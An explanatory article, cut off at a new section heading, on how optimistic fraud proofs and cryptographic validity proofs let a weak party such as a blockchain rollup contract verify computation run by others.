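# Optimistic fraud proofs and validity proofs: two ways to verify outsourced computation

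## The problem of relying on a computation someone else ran

Fraud proofs and validity proofs are two ways to check a computation that someone else ran. They matter when the party relying on the result has too little computing power to repeat the work. Both start from a claim that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output. In an optimistic design, the claim stands unless someone objects and shows that it is false. The evidence they present is called a fraud proof, or a fault proof in some systems. The alternative design requires every claim to come with a validity proof, a short cryptographic proof that the output is correct.

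Cryptographers developed the theory of both methods between the early 1990s and the early 2010s. The largest users today are blockchains (ledgers that many independent computers keep in agreement), particularly rollups. A rollup is a fast system that does its computing off a slower, more secure blockchain and reports the results to it. *Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann et al., 2025) puts the assets that Ethereum's rollups secure at more than $55 billion. Customers who rent machines to train or run AI models have much the same problem, usually with no guarantee. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) gives the example of a lazy provider that trains a language model for less time than it claims and returns an approximate result. A malicious provider could plant a backdoor in the model.

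### Why repeating the work is no answer

Suppose Alice has a powerful computer and Bob has a weak one. They agree on a function f and an input x, and Alice tells Bob that f(x) = y. Bob is the referee, and everyone trusts him to decide honestly whether to accept a claim, but nobody has reason to trust Alice. This example comes from an online book by eth-act, a project that works on validity proofs for Ethereum.

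If Bob could run f on x himself and compare the answers, he would not have needed Alice. Having a trusted third party repeat the run doesn't help either, because, as Arun and colleagues observe, Bob could have given that party the job in the first place. He could instead pay several providers and accept the majority answer, but that works only if most of them are honest, which is a lot to assume in a system where one person can easily open a thousand accounts.

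A blockchain can be trusted to settle disputes because many machines check everything, but that repetition also limits how much it can compute. Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on each new block of transactions, all re-run every transaction in the block before voting, so ten thousand of them get through no more work than one. To let modest hardware keep up, the protocol measures each operation in gas, a unit of computational effort, and caps the gas in a block. An addition uses 3 gas and a simple transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, uses 21,000, according to *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (Donno, 2022). By eth-act's figures, the cap limits Ethereum to about 15 to 20 transactions a second. Ethereum could raise the cap, but validators would then need stronger machines and fewer people could run one.

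### Two answers

One answer is for Bob to accept Alice's claim provisionally and let other people look for mistakes. Alice, now the proposer, posts the claim along with a bond, a deposit that she loses if the claim proves false. During a challenge window, anyone with a strong enough computer can run f, compare the result with y and, if the two differ, become a challenger. Bob then takes the two sides through bisection, a procedure that repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains, and he checks that step himself. If nobody objects before the window closes, he accepts y without computing anything. Someone other than Alice still has to run f to know whether to object, but it no longer has to be Bob.

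The other answer puts the extra work on Alice. She sends Bob a validity proof along with y, either generating it herself or buying it from a specialised prover, and Bob checks it in far less time than it takes to run f. He needs no challengers or waiting period, and the same proof will convince any number of other people. Generating the proof, however, takes much more computation than running f. Bob can trust the result if the proof system is sound, which means that false claims cannot be proved. He also wants it to be complete, which means that true claims can always be proved. eth-act's book notes that either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

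### Programs, traces and hashes

Both approaches assume that f has exactly one correct output on x. The program must therefore be deterministic, which means that the same input gives the same output, down to the last bit, on every machine. Ordinary software is often not deterministic. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips may add the numbers in different orders. Two honest providers would then report different results, and one of them would wrongly be found to have cheated in a dispute.

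With a deterministic program it becomes possible to say where a false result went wrong. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, a paper on dispute procedures for rollups, set the matter out as follows. Everyone agrees on an initial state S₀, where a state is the entire contents of the machine's memory and registers at one moment, and on a function called step that advances the machine by one instruction. Every later state then follows from the one before it:

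Sₜ = step(Sₜ₋₁)

The execution trace is the full sequence of states. Suppose two parties agree on S₀ but disagree about the final state. Then there must be some t for which they agree on Sₜ₋₁ but not on Sₜ. At least one of them has applied the step function wrongly there, and a referee who can carry out one instruction can find out who.

States can be gigabytes in size, so in practice the parties exchange hashes of them. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same string. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to the data without revealing it. The publisher cannot later pass off different data as the original.

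A Merkle tree extends this to large collections and lets the publisher reveal one item without revealing them all. Suppose the items are a, b, c and d, and H is the hash function. The publisher computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), hashes those two results together, and publishes only this last hash, the root. To show later that c was the third item, the publisher hands over c, d and H(a, b). The recipient computes H(c, d), hashes H(a, b) and H(c, d) together, and compares the result with the published root. For n items the publisher hands over log₂ n + 1 values (Micali, 2000, *Computationally Sound Proofs*), so a tree of about a million items needs only 21.

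A commitment does not guarantee that the data are correct, because a worker can commit to a wrong result as easily as to a right one.

### A blockchain as the referee

In a rollup, the referee is a contract, which is a program that runs on the slower blockchain (the base chain). The contract cannot re-run the rollup's transactions, because that would use up the gas that the rollup exists to save. Instead, it stores a state root, which is the root of a Merkle tree over the rollup's whole state, including every account and balance. After each batch of transactions, the proposer posts a new state root. In doing so, the proposer claims that applying the rollup's transaction rules (the program) to the old state and the batch (the input) produces the new state represented by that root (the output).

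A great deal of money depends on that short string. Users put funds into a rollup by locking them in a contract on the base chain. To withdraw, they give up the funds on the rollup, show the contract a Merkle proof that the rollup's record contains their exit, and collect the locked money. The proof shows only that the record contains the exit, so it would be valid even if the record were false. Donno describes the corresponding attack on Plasma, an older relative of the rollup. A thief invents a state in which he owns 1,000 ether, posts its root, and presents a valid Merkle proof against it.

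So the contract must not pay out until there are grounds to trust the root. That point is called finality, and after it the contract will no longer reverse a result. An optimistic rollup reaches finality when the challenge window closes, and a user withdrawing to Ethereum waits roughly seven days, according to *Optimistic Rollups*, a page of Ethereum's documentation. A rollup with validity proofs reaches it when the contract has verified the proof.

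A referee can fail by accepting a wrong result, which is a safety failure, or by no longer accepting correct results, which is a liveness failure. In a rollup, a safety failure can let someone steal users' money, while a liveness failure can leave it stuck.

### Why the data must be public

Challengers need the transaction data because they can recognise a false state root only by re-running the transactions and comparing the results. If a proposer posts a root and withholds the data, honest observers may well suspect fraud, but they cannot build a fraud proof, and the challenge window closes without one.

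The problem arose before rollups with light clients, programs that download only a small part of a blockchain and otherwise trust that most block producers are honest. To protect them, Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018) proposed in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* that computers holding the full data should send light clients a fraud proof whenever a block broke the rules. Feist (2019), in *Primer on data availability checks*, explains that fraud proofs alone would leave a gap, because a large majority of block producers could sign a block and withhold some of its contents, perhaps fraudulent transactions that they planned to reveal later.

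Al-Bassam and colleagues showed how light clients can use random sampling to check that the data are available. The producer first expands the data with redundant information so that missing pieces can be rebuilt from the rest. Hiding even a little of the original data then requires withholding about half of the expanded data. A light client that requests one random piece has an even chance of noticing. If it requests 100, the chance that it receives them all even though the data are unavailable is about 10⁻³⁰, according to *Data availability*, another page of Ethereum's documentation.

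Most rollups instead post their data on the base chain. Ethereum provides cheap storage for this data in blobs, which it deletes after about 18 days. That is long enough for a challenger who has seven days to dispute a result.

Validity proofs remove the danger of a false root, but the data must still be available. Without the state, users cannot look up their balances or build the Merkle proofs that withdrawals require, and nobody else can take over from an operator who disappears. Withholding data can cause a safety failure in an optimistic rollup, whereas it causes a liveness failure in a rollup with validity proofs. Rollups with validity proofs can also publish less data. Chaliasos and colleagues note that some post only the state changes from each batch and leave out the transactions.

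### Where the two ideas came from

The challenge-based approach goes back to work on cloud computing. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) gave a protocol for a weak client who hires several servers to run the same computation. The client is sure to identify the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds of questioning grows logarithmically with the length of the computation, and the only cryptography the protocol uses is a hash function. They also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on commercial clouds. The model takes its name from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

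Nehab and colleagues credit work on refereed delegation with the basic method of optimistic rollups, in which a party claims a result by posting a state hash, bisection narrows any dispute to one step, and the referee executes that step. According to Donno, John Adler and Mikerah Quintyne-Collins presented the first optimistic rollup design in 2019. Rollups make a somewhat different assumption about honest participants. In refereed delegation, the client hires the servers and gives each of them the job, so any honest server will have run the program. A rollup needs at least one honest party to choose to run the program and to get any objection to the base chain in time. In both settings, the referee accepts a wrong answer if every participant is dishonest.

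Validity proofs descend from succinct arguments. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy described a method by which "a single PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", a line that appears in *Zero knowledge proofs for scaling blockchains* (2024), a post by StarkWare, the company behind the rollup Starknet. Their method writes a proof in a special form, so that a checker who reads a few randomly chosen places will probably notice any error. The prover still had to send the whole proof, which was enormous. *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (Kilian, 1992) avoided this by having the prover commit to the proof with a Merkle tree and reveal only the places the checker asked to see.

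Micali then removed the back-and-forth between prover and checker, so that the prover sends only one short certificate, and extended the method to every computation. A certificate establishes that program M, on input x, outputs y in t steps, which is a claim in the sense used here. The prover builds the certificate from the complete execution trace, which already proves the claim but is far too long to be practical. The checker's work grows so slowly with t that squaring t multiplies the work by at most a constant.

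Because the certificates are so short, certificates for false claims exist, and the guarantee is only that nobody with realistic computing power will ever find one. Cryptographers therefore prefer the word "argument" to "proof", though "proof" is the standard term in the blockchain world.

### The "zero-knowledge" misnomer

Kilian's construction was also zero-knowledge, meaning that the checker learned nothing from it except that the statement was true. Micali didn't need the secrecy and kept only the shortness. Rollup builders have mostly done the same, but they kept the name, so a rollup with validity proofs is usually called a "zero-knowledge rollup" or "ZK rollup".

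Whether a proof is short is independent of whether it hides secrets. According to eth-act's book, many proof systems in the literature hide secrets but produce proofs that are not short, while the systems that prove Ethereum's computations produce short proofs that generally hide nothing. A typical rollup would gain little from hiding information in the proof, since it publishes its transactions or state changes publicly.

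A true zero-knowledge proof hides the private information that the prover used. The contract still needs the statement it is checking, which is that this batch leads from this old state root to this new one. Ethereum's page *Zero-knowledge rollups* adds to the confusion by wrongly saying that validity proofs establish a statement "without revealing the statement itself". StarkWare, which sells the technology, concedes that "validity proofs" is the better term, and Chaliasos and colleagues consider "validity rollup" more fitting. "ZK" also appears in "zkVM", the name for a virtual machine that runs ordinary programs and lets a prover back those runs with validity proofs. There too, "ZK" usually means only that the proof is short and quick to check.

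## How a dispute is settled when a claim is challenged

Suppose Alice, a rollup's proposer, posts a state root for the latest batch of transactions along with her bond. Carol runs the same batch on her own machine and gets a different root. The referee can execute only one instruction, so Alice and Carol must first find the one they disagree on.

### A dispute over sixteen steps

The simplest procedure resembles the one that Arbitrum, a large optimistic rollup on Ethereum, deployed in 2020. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes it before presenting its replacement. Both sides start from the same machine state S₀, which contains the program, the old state root and the batch. Suppose the program takes 16 steps and Alice's machine goes wrong at step 11, so her states are correct up to S₁₀ and wrong from S₁₁ to S₁₆. Carol's states are all correct. At this point, they know that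 their hashes of S₁₆ differ, but not at which step their states first differed.

Carol posts an objection and her own bond. Alice must now post the hash of the state halfway through, and Carol compares it with her own and picks the half that she disputes. They repeat this until one step is left:

| Alice posts her hash of | Carol's own hash is | Carol disputes | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
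| S₈ | the same | the second half | 9 to 16 |
| S₁₂ | different | the first half | 9 to 12 |
| S₁₀ | the same | the second half | 11 and 12 |
| S₁₁ | different | the first half | 11 |

Alice then has to prove to the referee that instruction 11, applied to S₁₀, gives the S₁₁ she posted. It doesn't, so her proof fails. The referee rejects her root, keeps her bond and returns Carol's.

Carol may also receive some of Alice's money, which helps pay for her computing and transaction fees. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a scheme in which the winner gets half of the loser's deposit and the system destroys the rest. Someone who stages a dispute between two of her own accounts therefore still loses money.

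Four halvings were enough because 16 is 2⁴. A trace of 2²⁶ steps, about 67 million, needs 26 halvings, and doubling its length adds one more. Arbitrum's deployed version needed fewer rounds. A party posted several evenly spaced hashes at once, which cut the disputed stretch into k parts instead of two. With k = 4, a trace of 2²⁶ steps takes 13 rounds. The challenger also had to divide the part she picked with hashes of her own, and the other party then chose among her parts. This halved the number of rounds again because nobody used a turn only to choose.

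The players also take turns posting hashes on Optimism, another large rollup. Under Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* specification, a player can "attack" a hash she disagrees with by posting one for an earlier state, or "defend" a hash she agrees with by posting one for a later state. In the example, Carol attacks Alice's S₁₆ with her own S₈. Alice defends S₈ by posting her S₁₂, Carol attacks that with S₁₀, and Alice defends S₁₀ by posting her S₁₁. Carol then has the contract run instruction 11 on S₁₀, and the result doesn't match Alice's hash. Each hash carries its own bond. According to Optimism's *Honest Challenger (Fault Dispute Game)*, an honest challenger gets all her bonds back and collects the bond on each claim she counters.

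### Why the honest side wins

Suppose first that Carol is honest. She and Alice agree on the starting state, but Alice's final hash is wrong. Carol picks the second half if what Alice posts for the midpoint is right, and the first half if it is wrong. In both cases the remaining stretch starts from a correct state and ends in a false one. This holds after every round, so the dispute ends with one instruction that has a correct state before it and a false state after it. Alice cannot produce a valid proof that the instruction leads from the first state to the second.

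Alice may lie during the dispute, but a lie only changes the step at which she loses. If she posts a false hash for S₈ in the first round, Carol disputes steps 1 to 8, and Alice eventually has to justify a false step among them.

If Alice is honest and Carol objects to a correct root, all of Alice's midpoints are correct, so both halves of the disputed claim are true in every round. Alice can then prove whichever step Carol narrows the dispute to.

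A dishonest party can also stop answering. Arbitrum's procedure therefore gave each side a clock that ran only during its turn, as in chess, and a side whose clock ran out lost. The clocks have to allow enough time that an attacker cannot win by temporarily keeping an honest party's replies off the base chain.

### How the referee checks one step

The referee can check an instruction even though it has only a hash of the machine's memory, which may be several gigabytes. As Nehab and Teixeira explain, the hash is the root of a Merkle tree over every word in the machine's memory and registers. The party proving the step supplies an access log, which lists each read and write that the instruction makes. Each entry gives the address, the value stored there before the access, and the neighbouring hashes that connect this value to the root. For a memory of 2³⁰ words, that is 30 hashes per entry.

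Say instruction 11 adds the number at one address, 7, to the number at another, 5, and stores the sum in place of the 5. The referee has its own implementation of the instruction set and works through the log:

1. It checks the instruction and both numbers against the agreed root of S₁₀.
2. It computes 7 + 5 = 12.
3. It replaces the 5 with 12 and uses the same neighbouring hashes to compute the new root.

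The referee makes any other changes the instruction requires, such as moving on to the next instruction. This gives it the hash of the true S₁₁, which it compares with the hash Alice posted. Alice could try to defend her claim by writing 8 in the log instead of 7, but the hashes would no longer produce the root of S₁₀ unless she found two inputs with the same hash.

Some instructions need data from outside the machine's memory, such as the rollup's transactions. On Optimism, a player must first load the data into a contract that stores it under its hash, which prevents anyone from substituting different data.

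### The program that the referee enforces

The argument that the honest party wins assumes a deterministic program. To ensure this, Nehab and Teixeira isolate their emulator from every outside source of randomness, so that it passes through the same states on any computer. According to *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022), Arbitrum and Optimism removed decimal (floating-point) arithmetic from their machines. The parties must also agree on the number of steps. If a program stops early, its last state repeats until the trace reaches the fixed length.

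The referee's one-step rule also has to match the program that the rollup is supposed to run, and this is harder to guarantee. Ye and colleagues explain that Arbitrum and Optimism compile a modified version of their own node software into simple instructions. The referee checks the steps of this compiled program and does not check the transaction rules separately. If a bug in the program credits a thief with money, the thief's root passes the referee's check. Carol might run other software that applies the rules correctly, but she could not defend her result, because the compiled program does not produce it.

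Ye and colleagues proposed having the referee check Ethereum's own instructions instead. Different node programs would then produce the same trace, and none would have to reproduce another's bugs. The researchers adapted two existing programs, changing 99 lines of code in Geth and 148 in Erigon. It would be enough for one honest party to run a program that followed the rules correctly, though the referee's code would also have to be correct.

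### When an attacker has many accounts

A single attacker with many accounts can post hundreds of false claims. Canetti and colleagues, whose protocol for hired servers is the basis of these disputes, suggested two ways to handle more than two parties. The referee can eliminate at least one dishonest party per round, or each party can dispute simultaneously with everyone who disagrees with it. Nehab and colleagues object that an attacker can prolong the first method indefinitely and overwhelm an honest party in the second.

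Arbitrum's first system ran many one-against-one disputes in parallel but allowed each party only one at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attack on it. The attacker posts a false claim from one account and uses all his other accounts to post bonds on the correct claim. If he can influence the order of transactions, he can make the first account dispute each of the others before it disputes an honest party. The other accounts all lose on purpose, as slowly as their time limits allow. An honest party still wins eventually, but the wait grows with the number of accounts the attacker uses. Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group of somewhat more than ten parties take part.

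A party that posts a correct final hash can still lose the dispute by giving a false hash for the midpoint. Honest parties therefore could not rely on one another's claims, and each had to post its own bond. A simple knockout tournament between final hashes would also fail, because an accomplice could post the correct hash and deliberately lose, eliminating it.

Nehab and Teixeira solved this by making every party commit to the whole trace at the start. A party hashes each state in turn and builds a Merkle tree with those hashes as leaves, and the root is the computation hash. To bisect, a party reveals the two hashes directly below the disputed one, and the referee checks that they hash together to the disputed one. Nobody can find another pair that does, so there is only one valid reply at each point, and anyone who has the trace can give it.

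In the 16-step example, Alice's and Carol's trees have the same hash over S₁ to S₈, so the dispute moves to the right half. They differ over S₉ to S₁₂ but agree over S₉ and S₁₀, which narrows the dispute to S₁₁. Alice can no longer change her claim about S₈ partway through the dispute. Nehab and colleagues write that computation hashes "reveal lies instead of just liars". An attacker can still commit to a trace that passes through false states and ends in the correct one, but that trace has a different computation hash. The referee therefore treats it as a separate claim, and its defeat does not affect the true one.

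Hashing the machine's state after every instruction would be very slow, so the parties can narrow the dispute in levels. In an example from Alvarez and colleagues, the trace has 2⁵⁵ instructions, and the parties first commit to one state in every 2²⁵, which takes 2³⁰ hashes. Once they find the disputed stretch, they commit to the 2²⁵ states inside it. In Arbitrum's current system, according to its *Overview of BoLD*, the parties first find the disputed block, then a large step within it, and finally a single instruction.

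### Handling all claims together

That system is BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), which went live on Arbitrum's main chain on 12 February 2025, according to Arbitrum. Anyone may now take part. The contract keeps all the claims in one graph instead of running separate matches, with each competing commitment to the whole trace at the top. When someone bisects a claim, the contract adds its two halves below it as smaller claims. If two competing claims have a half in common, both link to the same entry.

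Alvarez and colleagues call two entries rivals if they cover the same steps and agree on everything before those steps, but commit to different states within them. An honest party bisects any part of the true claim that has a rival. Once a part with a rival is only one step long, she proves that step.

The contract picks the winner with timers. Each entry has one, which runs while the entry has no rival and stops for good when a rival appears. The contract then computes a total for every entry:

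total = own timer + the smaller of the two halves' totals

The protocol uses the smaller of the two halves' timer totals because a claim about a stretch of the trace is false if either half is false. If nobody has bisected a claim, its total is just its own timer, and a proved step's total counts as infinite. The first claim about the whole trace whose total reaches a set threshold wins.

Alvarez and colleagues give an example with a four-step computation, measuring time in rounds, which on Ethereum could be blocks. The true claim enters in round 5. In round 12 an attacker posts a false claim and bisects it, so the true claim's timer stops at 7 rounds. An honest party then bisects the true claim, and the contract records this in round 15. The attacker's version of the first two steps was correct, so that half is already in the graph, with a timer running since round 12, and only the second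 half has a rival.

In round 20 the attacker posts another false claim, this time disputing the first half, and the honest party bisects that half too. By round 35 she has proved the single step that the attacker contested. If the attacker does nothing more, every unproved part at the bottom of the true claim has a running timer. Each false claim has at least one top-to-bottom line of entries whose timers have all stopped, so the claim's total can't grow, however long its other timers run.

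Optimism also handles all claims together, but its players commit only to individual states. An accomplice can therefore post a bad reply in defence of a correct root, but anyone else can post a better one beside it. When the clocks run out, the contract resolves the claims from the last replies upwards. A claim fails if any reply to it still stands, so one sound reply defeats an attack even if other players have posted bad ones.

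### Tournaments

Computation hashes also make a knockout tournament workable, because nobody can make a claim lose by defending it falsely. In Nehab and Teixeira's design, the referee pairs off the claims, settles each pair by bisection and eliminates the loser. They tested it on a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 households in about 10 billion instructions, running under Linux with ordinary tools such as Python and a database. One honest party competed against 300 dishonest machines. Some of these machines altered the meter readings before or after the program checked their signatures, and others changed the final bill. With 301 participants, the tournament took nine rounds, and the honest party won.

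A knockout is slow if an attacker can block honest parties' messages. The referee cannot tell a blocked party from one that refuses to answer, so in every round it must wait longer than an attacker could plausibly keep up the blocking before it eliminates anyone. Dave, the later design by Nehab and colleagues, uses short rounds instead. It sorts the claims into small groups, and each claim faces all the others in its group at the same time. The referee demotes a claim that fails to win all its matches and eliminates it only after a fixed number of demotions. Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker can block messages only for a limited total time, and they set the number of demotions high enough that blocking alone cannot eliminate the true claim.

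Take a true claim T and false claims A, B and C, in groups of two, with elimination at the third demotion and no blocking. One possible course is:

| Round | Winners | Demotions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T beats A, B beats C | T 0, A 1, B 0, C 1 |
| 2 | T beats B, A beats C | T 0, A 1, B 1, C 2 |
| 3 | T beats A, B beats C | T 0, A 2, B 1, C out |
| 4 | T beats B, A has no opponent | T 0, A 2, B 2 |
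| 5 | T beats A, B has no opponent | T 0, A out, B 2 |
| 6 | T beats B | T 0, B out |

Before each round, Dave groups claims with similar numbers of demotions. If the attacker could choose the pairings, he would keep sacrificing the same half of his claims to protect the rest, and the tournament would last much longer.

Dave also avoids narrowing disputes in levels, by using much larger steps. Shoup notes in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that one step in Dave is a whole block of transactions. With steps that long, it is practical to hash the state after each one, so the parties can commit to every step from the start. But the referee can't execute a whole block, so once bisection has isolated the disputed block, a party must supply a validity proof for that block alone.

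## How a validity proof is made and checked

Dave, a fraud-proof algorithm, requires a validity proof only at the end of a dispute. But in a validity rollup, Alice must supply one with every state root. She runs the batch, records the execution trace, and turns the machine's rules into equations between polynomials. After she commits to the polynomials, Bob, the referee, checks the equations at a few random points.

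### Turning a trace into a polynomial

Take a program that starts with 1 and doubles it three times. Its trace is 1, 2, 4, 8. Alice looks for a polynomial P that takes these values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and there is exactly one of degree 3 or less:

P(x) = (x³ + 5x + 6) / 6

The program's rule is that each value is twice the one before. P(x + 1) − 2P(x) must therefore be zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. Multiplied out, this expression equals −x(x − 1)(x − 2) / 6, which is indeed zero at all three points. In general, a polynomial is zero at 0, 1 and 2 exactly when x(x − 1)(x − 2) divides it without a remainder. Alice can therefore replace the three separate steps with one equation, in which Q is the quotient (here −1/6):

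P(x + 1) − 2P(x) = Q(x) · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

The input and output add two conditions, P(0) = 1 and P(3) = 8.

Suppose Alice claims that the output is 10. Her trace has the right start and a wrong end, so at least one step must break the rule. She might use 1, 2, 5, 10, where only the second doubling is wrong. The polynomial through these values is x² + 1, and the left side of the equation becomes −x(x − 2). This equals 1 at x = 1, where it should be 0, so the division leaves a remainder and no polynomial Q can make the equation true.

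### Why a random point exposes a false step

Alice can still submit some Q, such as −1/9, and hope it passes. Bob picks a random number r, asks for P(r), P(r + 1) and Q(r), and checks the equation at r. If he picks 10, both sides equal −80 and Alice passes. She also passes at 0 and 2, but fails everywhere else.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree on at most d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d zeros. Both sides of Alice's equation have degree at most 3, so if they differ, they agree on at most three points. A single false step makes the equation fail at almost every point, so Bob doesn't need to know which step was false, whereas Alice and Carol have to search for it in a dispute.

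Provers do this arithmetic in a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a prime, where division never needs rounding. Modulo 97, for example, 1/6 is 81, because 6 × 81 = 486, which leaves a remainder of 1. If Bob picks r from those 97 numbers, Alice's chance of passing is 3/97.

For a realistic case, take d = 2²⁰, about a million, and a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements. One random check then misses a false claim with a probability of at most

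2²⁰ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁴⁴

or about 1 in 18 trillion. That would be ample if Alice had a single attempt, but she can usually make many in private, and 2⁴⁴ attempts are well within reach of modern hardware. Checking a second, independent point lowers the probability to 2⁻⁸⁸. A field of 2¹²⁸ elements lowers it to 2⁻¹⁰⁸ with one point. Many systems keep the trace in a small field, where arithmetic is fast, and take only the random points from a larger "extension" field, each of whose elements consists of several small-field numbers. Four 31-bit numbers give about 124 bits.

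### Committing to the polynomials

If Alice knew that r would be 10, she could choose Q = −1/9 and pass. She must therefore commit to P and Q before she learns r. Bob also needs assurance that P and Q have low degree, because without a degree limit Alice could construct a Q that passed at nearly every point in the field.

One way to commit uses only hashes. Alice evaluates P at many more points than the trace has rows, puts the values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A procedure known as FRI then tests the degree by folding the polynomial in half repeatedly. Take x³ + 5x + 6, which is 6P(x) from the honest trace. Its even part is 6 and its odd part is x(x² + 5). Bob picks a random number, say 2, and Alice writes y for x² and commits to

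6 + 2(y + 5) = 2y + 16

The degree has fallen from 3 to 1, and another fold leaves a constant. A polynomial of degree one million needs about 20 folds. Bob then opens the trees at random places to check that Alice folded correctly. For example, the original polynomial is 12 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. Half the sum of these values gives the even part, 6, and half the difference gives y + 5, also 6. The folded polynomial should therefore be 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 at y = 1, and it is. Each spot check catches a cheat only some of the time, so a proof contains dozens of them, along with their hashes.

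The main alternative, KZG, shrinks the commitment to one point on an elliptic curve. A setup ceremony generates a secret number s and publishes s, s², s³ and so on in disguised form. Anyone can add the disguised numbers or multiply them by known ones, but nobody can recover s. Alice uses them to compute a disguised P(s), which is her commitment. To show that P(r) = v, she commits in the same way to W(x) = (P(x) − v) / (x − r), which is a polynomial only if her statement is true. Bob confirms that P(s) − v = W(s)(s − r) by using a pairing, an operation that can check one multiplication of disguised numbers.

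Anyone who learned s could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute to the ceremony, and s stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their contribution. *Measuring SNARK performance*, a 2022 analysis by the research group of the venture investor a16z crypto, reports that the largest ceremonies had produced keys of several dozen gigabytes. These keys supported computations of about 250 million gates, the additions and multiplications that a program is translated into.

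### Replacing Bob's questions with a hash

So far Alice and Bob have exchanged messages, which is impractical when Bob is a contract. Other people also can't tell whether the two agreed on the questions beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the exchange. Alice hashes everything up to the point where Bob would have sent r, and uses the result as r. Bob later recomputes the hash to check that she used the right number.

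The hash has to cover the claim itself, every earlier commitment and every earlier random number. If it left out the commitment to Q, for instance, Alice could compute r first and choose Q to suit it. Even with a complete hash, she can keep altering her commitments slightly and hashing again until she gets a lucky r, which is called grinding, so a 2⁻⁴⁴ chance per attempt is too high. For comparison, the rarest block hash that Bitcoin's miners had found by 2025 would take about 2⁹⁷ attempts on average.

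Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, set targets for systems that the Ethereum Foundation would like to use to prove Ethereum's own blocks. The systems were to reach 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year, meaning a forger would need about 2¹⁰⁰ and then 2¹²⁸ attempts. Over the same period, the maximum proof size was to fall from 600 to 300 KiB. These goals conflict because the extra spot checks that increase security also make a proof longer. Some systems had relied on fewer checks, based on mathematical conjectures that researchers have since disproved.

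### Pairing-based and hash-based proofs

Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). STARKs are the hash-based branch, and the T stands for "transparent", meaning that they need no secret setup. The three best-known designs compare as follows:

| | Groth16 | PLONK with KZG | STARK with FRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 128 bytes | under 1 kilobyte | often hundreds of kilobytes |
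| Secret setup | one for each circuit | one for all circuits up to a set size | none |
| Security rests on | elliptic curves with pairings | elliptic curves with pairings | a hash function |
| Would a large quantum computer break it? | yes | yes | no known attack |

A circuit here is the network of gates that represents a program.

Until recently, quantum computers were the main worry about the pairing-based designs. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash was vulnerable to today's computers (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. The warning presumably concerns BN254, the elliptic curve behind Tornado Cash's Groth16 proofs. *Appendix C* of an open textbook on proof systems also lists BN254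 as the curve for Groth16 and PLONK on Ethereum. An attacker who could break the curve could work out s from the published setup and prove any statement, true or false.

The same day, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin called another pairing curve, BLS12-381, "no longer comfortably safe". Torpey (2026) reported in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* that he was relying on rumours, not a published attack. Days earlier, US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The details are still secret, so outsiders can't tell how badly pairing-based proofs are affected, but hash-based proofs don't depend on these curves.

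### Virtual machines for proving ordinary programs

Writing the equations by hand for every new program would be slow and error-prone, so a zkVM's designers write them once for a whole processor. A developer can then write a program in a language such as Rust and compile it for that processor, usually RISC-V, an open design with as few as 47 basic instructions. All six zkVMs tested in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) use RISC-V.

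The trace is now a table with a row for each clock cycle and columns for the registers and other parts of the machine. Some rules are simple. The clock goes up by 1 in each row, and the address of the next instruction goes up by 4 unless the program jumps. A rule for addition must apply only to rows that contain an addition, so the table has a column that is 1 in those rows and 0 in all others:

isAdd · (result − a − b) = 0

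RISC-V registers typically hold 32 bits in these systems, so a sum that is too large wraps around. The correct rule for addition is therefore result = a + b − 2³² · carry. The prover must also show that carry is 0 or 1, with the equation carry · (carry − 1) = 0, and that the result lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. In a 31-bit field, a register's value does not fit into one field element, so the zkVM has to split each value into pieces and add the values piece by piece, as in written addition.

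Range checks are clumsy as equations, so zkVMs use lookup tables. The prover shows that each byte of the result appears in a list of the numbers from 0 to 255. For bitwise operations such as XOR, a table of 65,536 rows can hold the answer for every pair of bytes. *ZK-Tracer* (2026) describes the usual way to show that entries in one table match entries in another. After the prover has committed to the tables, two random numbers β and γ turn each row (a₁, a₂, …) into a fraction:

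1 / (γ + βa₁ + β²a₂ + …)

The prover adds up the fractions on each side. If both sides contain the same entries, in any order, the totals match; otherwise, they almost certainly differ. The prover must also compute and commit to an extra table of the running totals.

The proof must also show that each memory read returned the value most recently written to that address. The prover lists all reads and writes with their addresses, values and times, and uses totals like those above to show that they are consistent. In a dispute, the referee verifies each memory access with a chain of about 30 hashes, but proving that many hashes for every access would take a great deal of computation.

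The proof covers only the execution of the compiled program, so the referee will miss a bug in that program, as it would in a dispute.

### Splitting a proof and merging the parts

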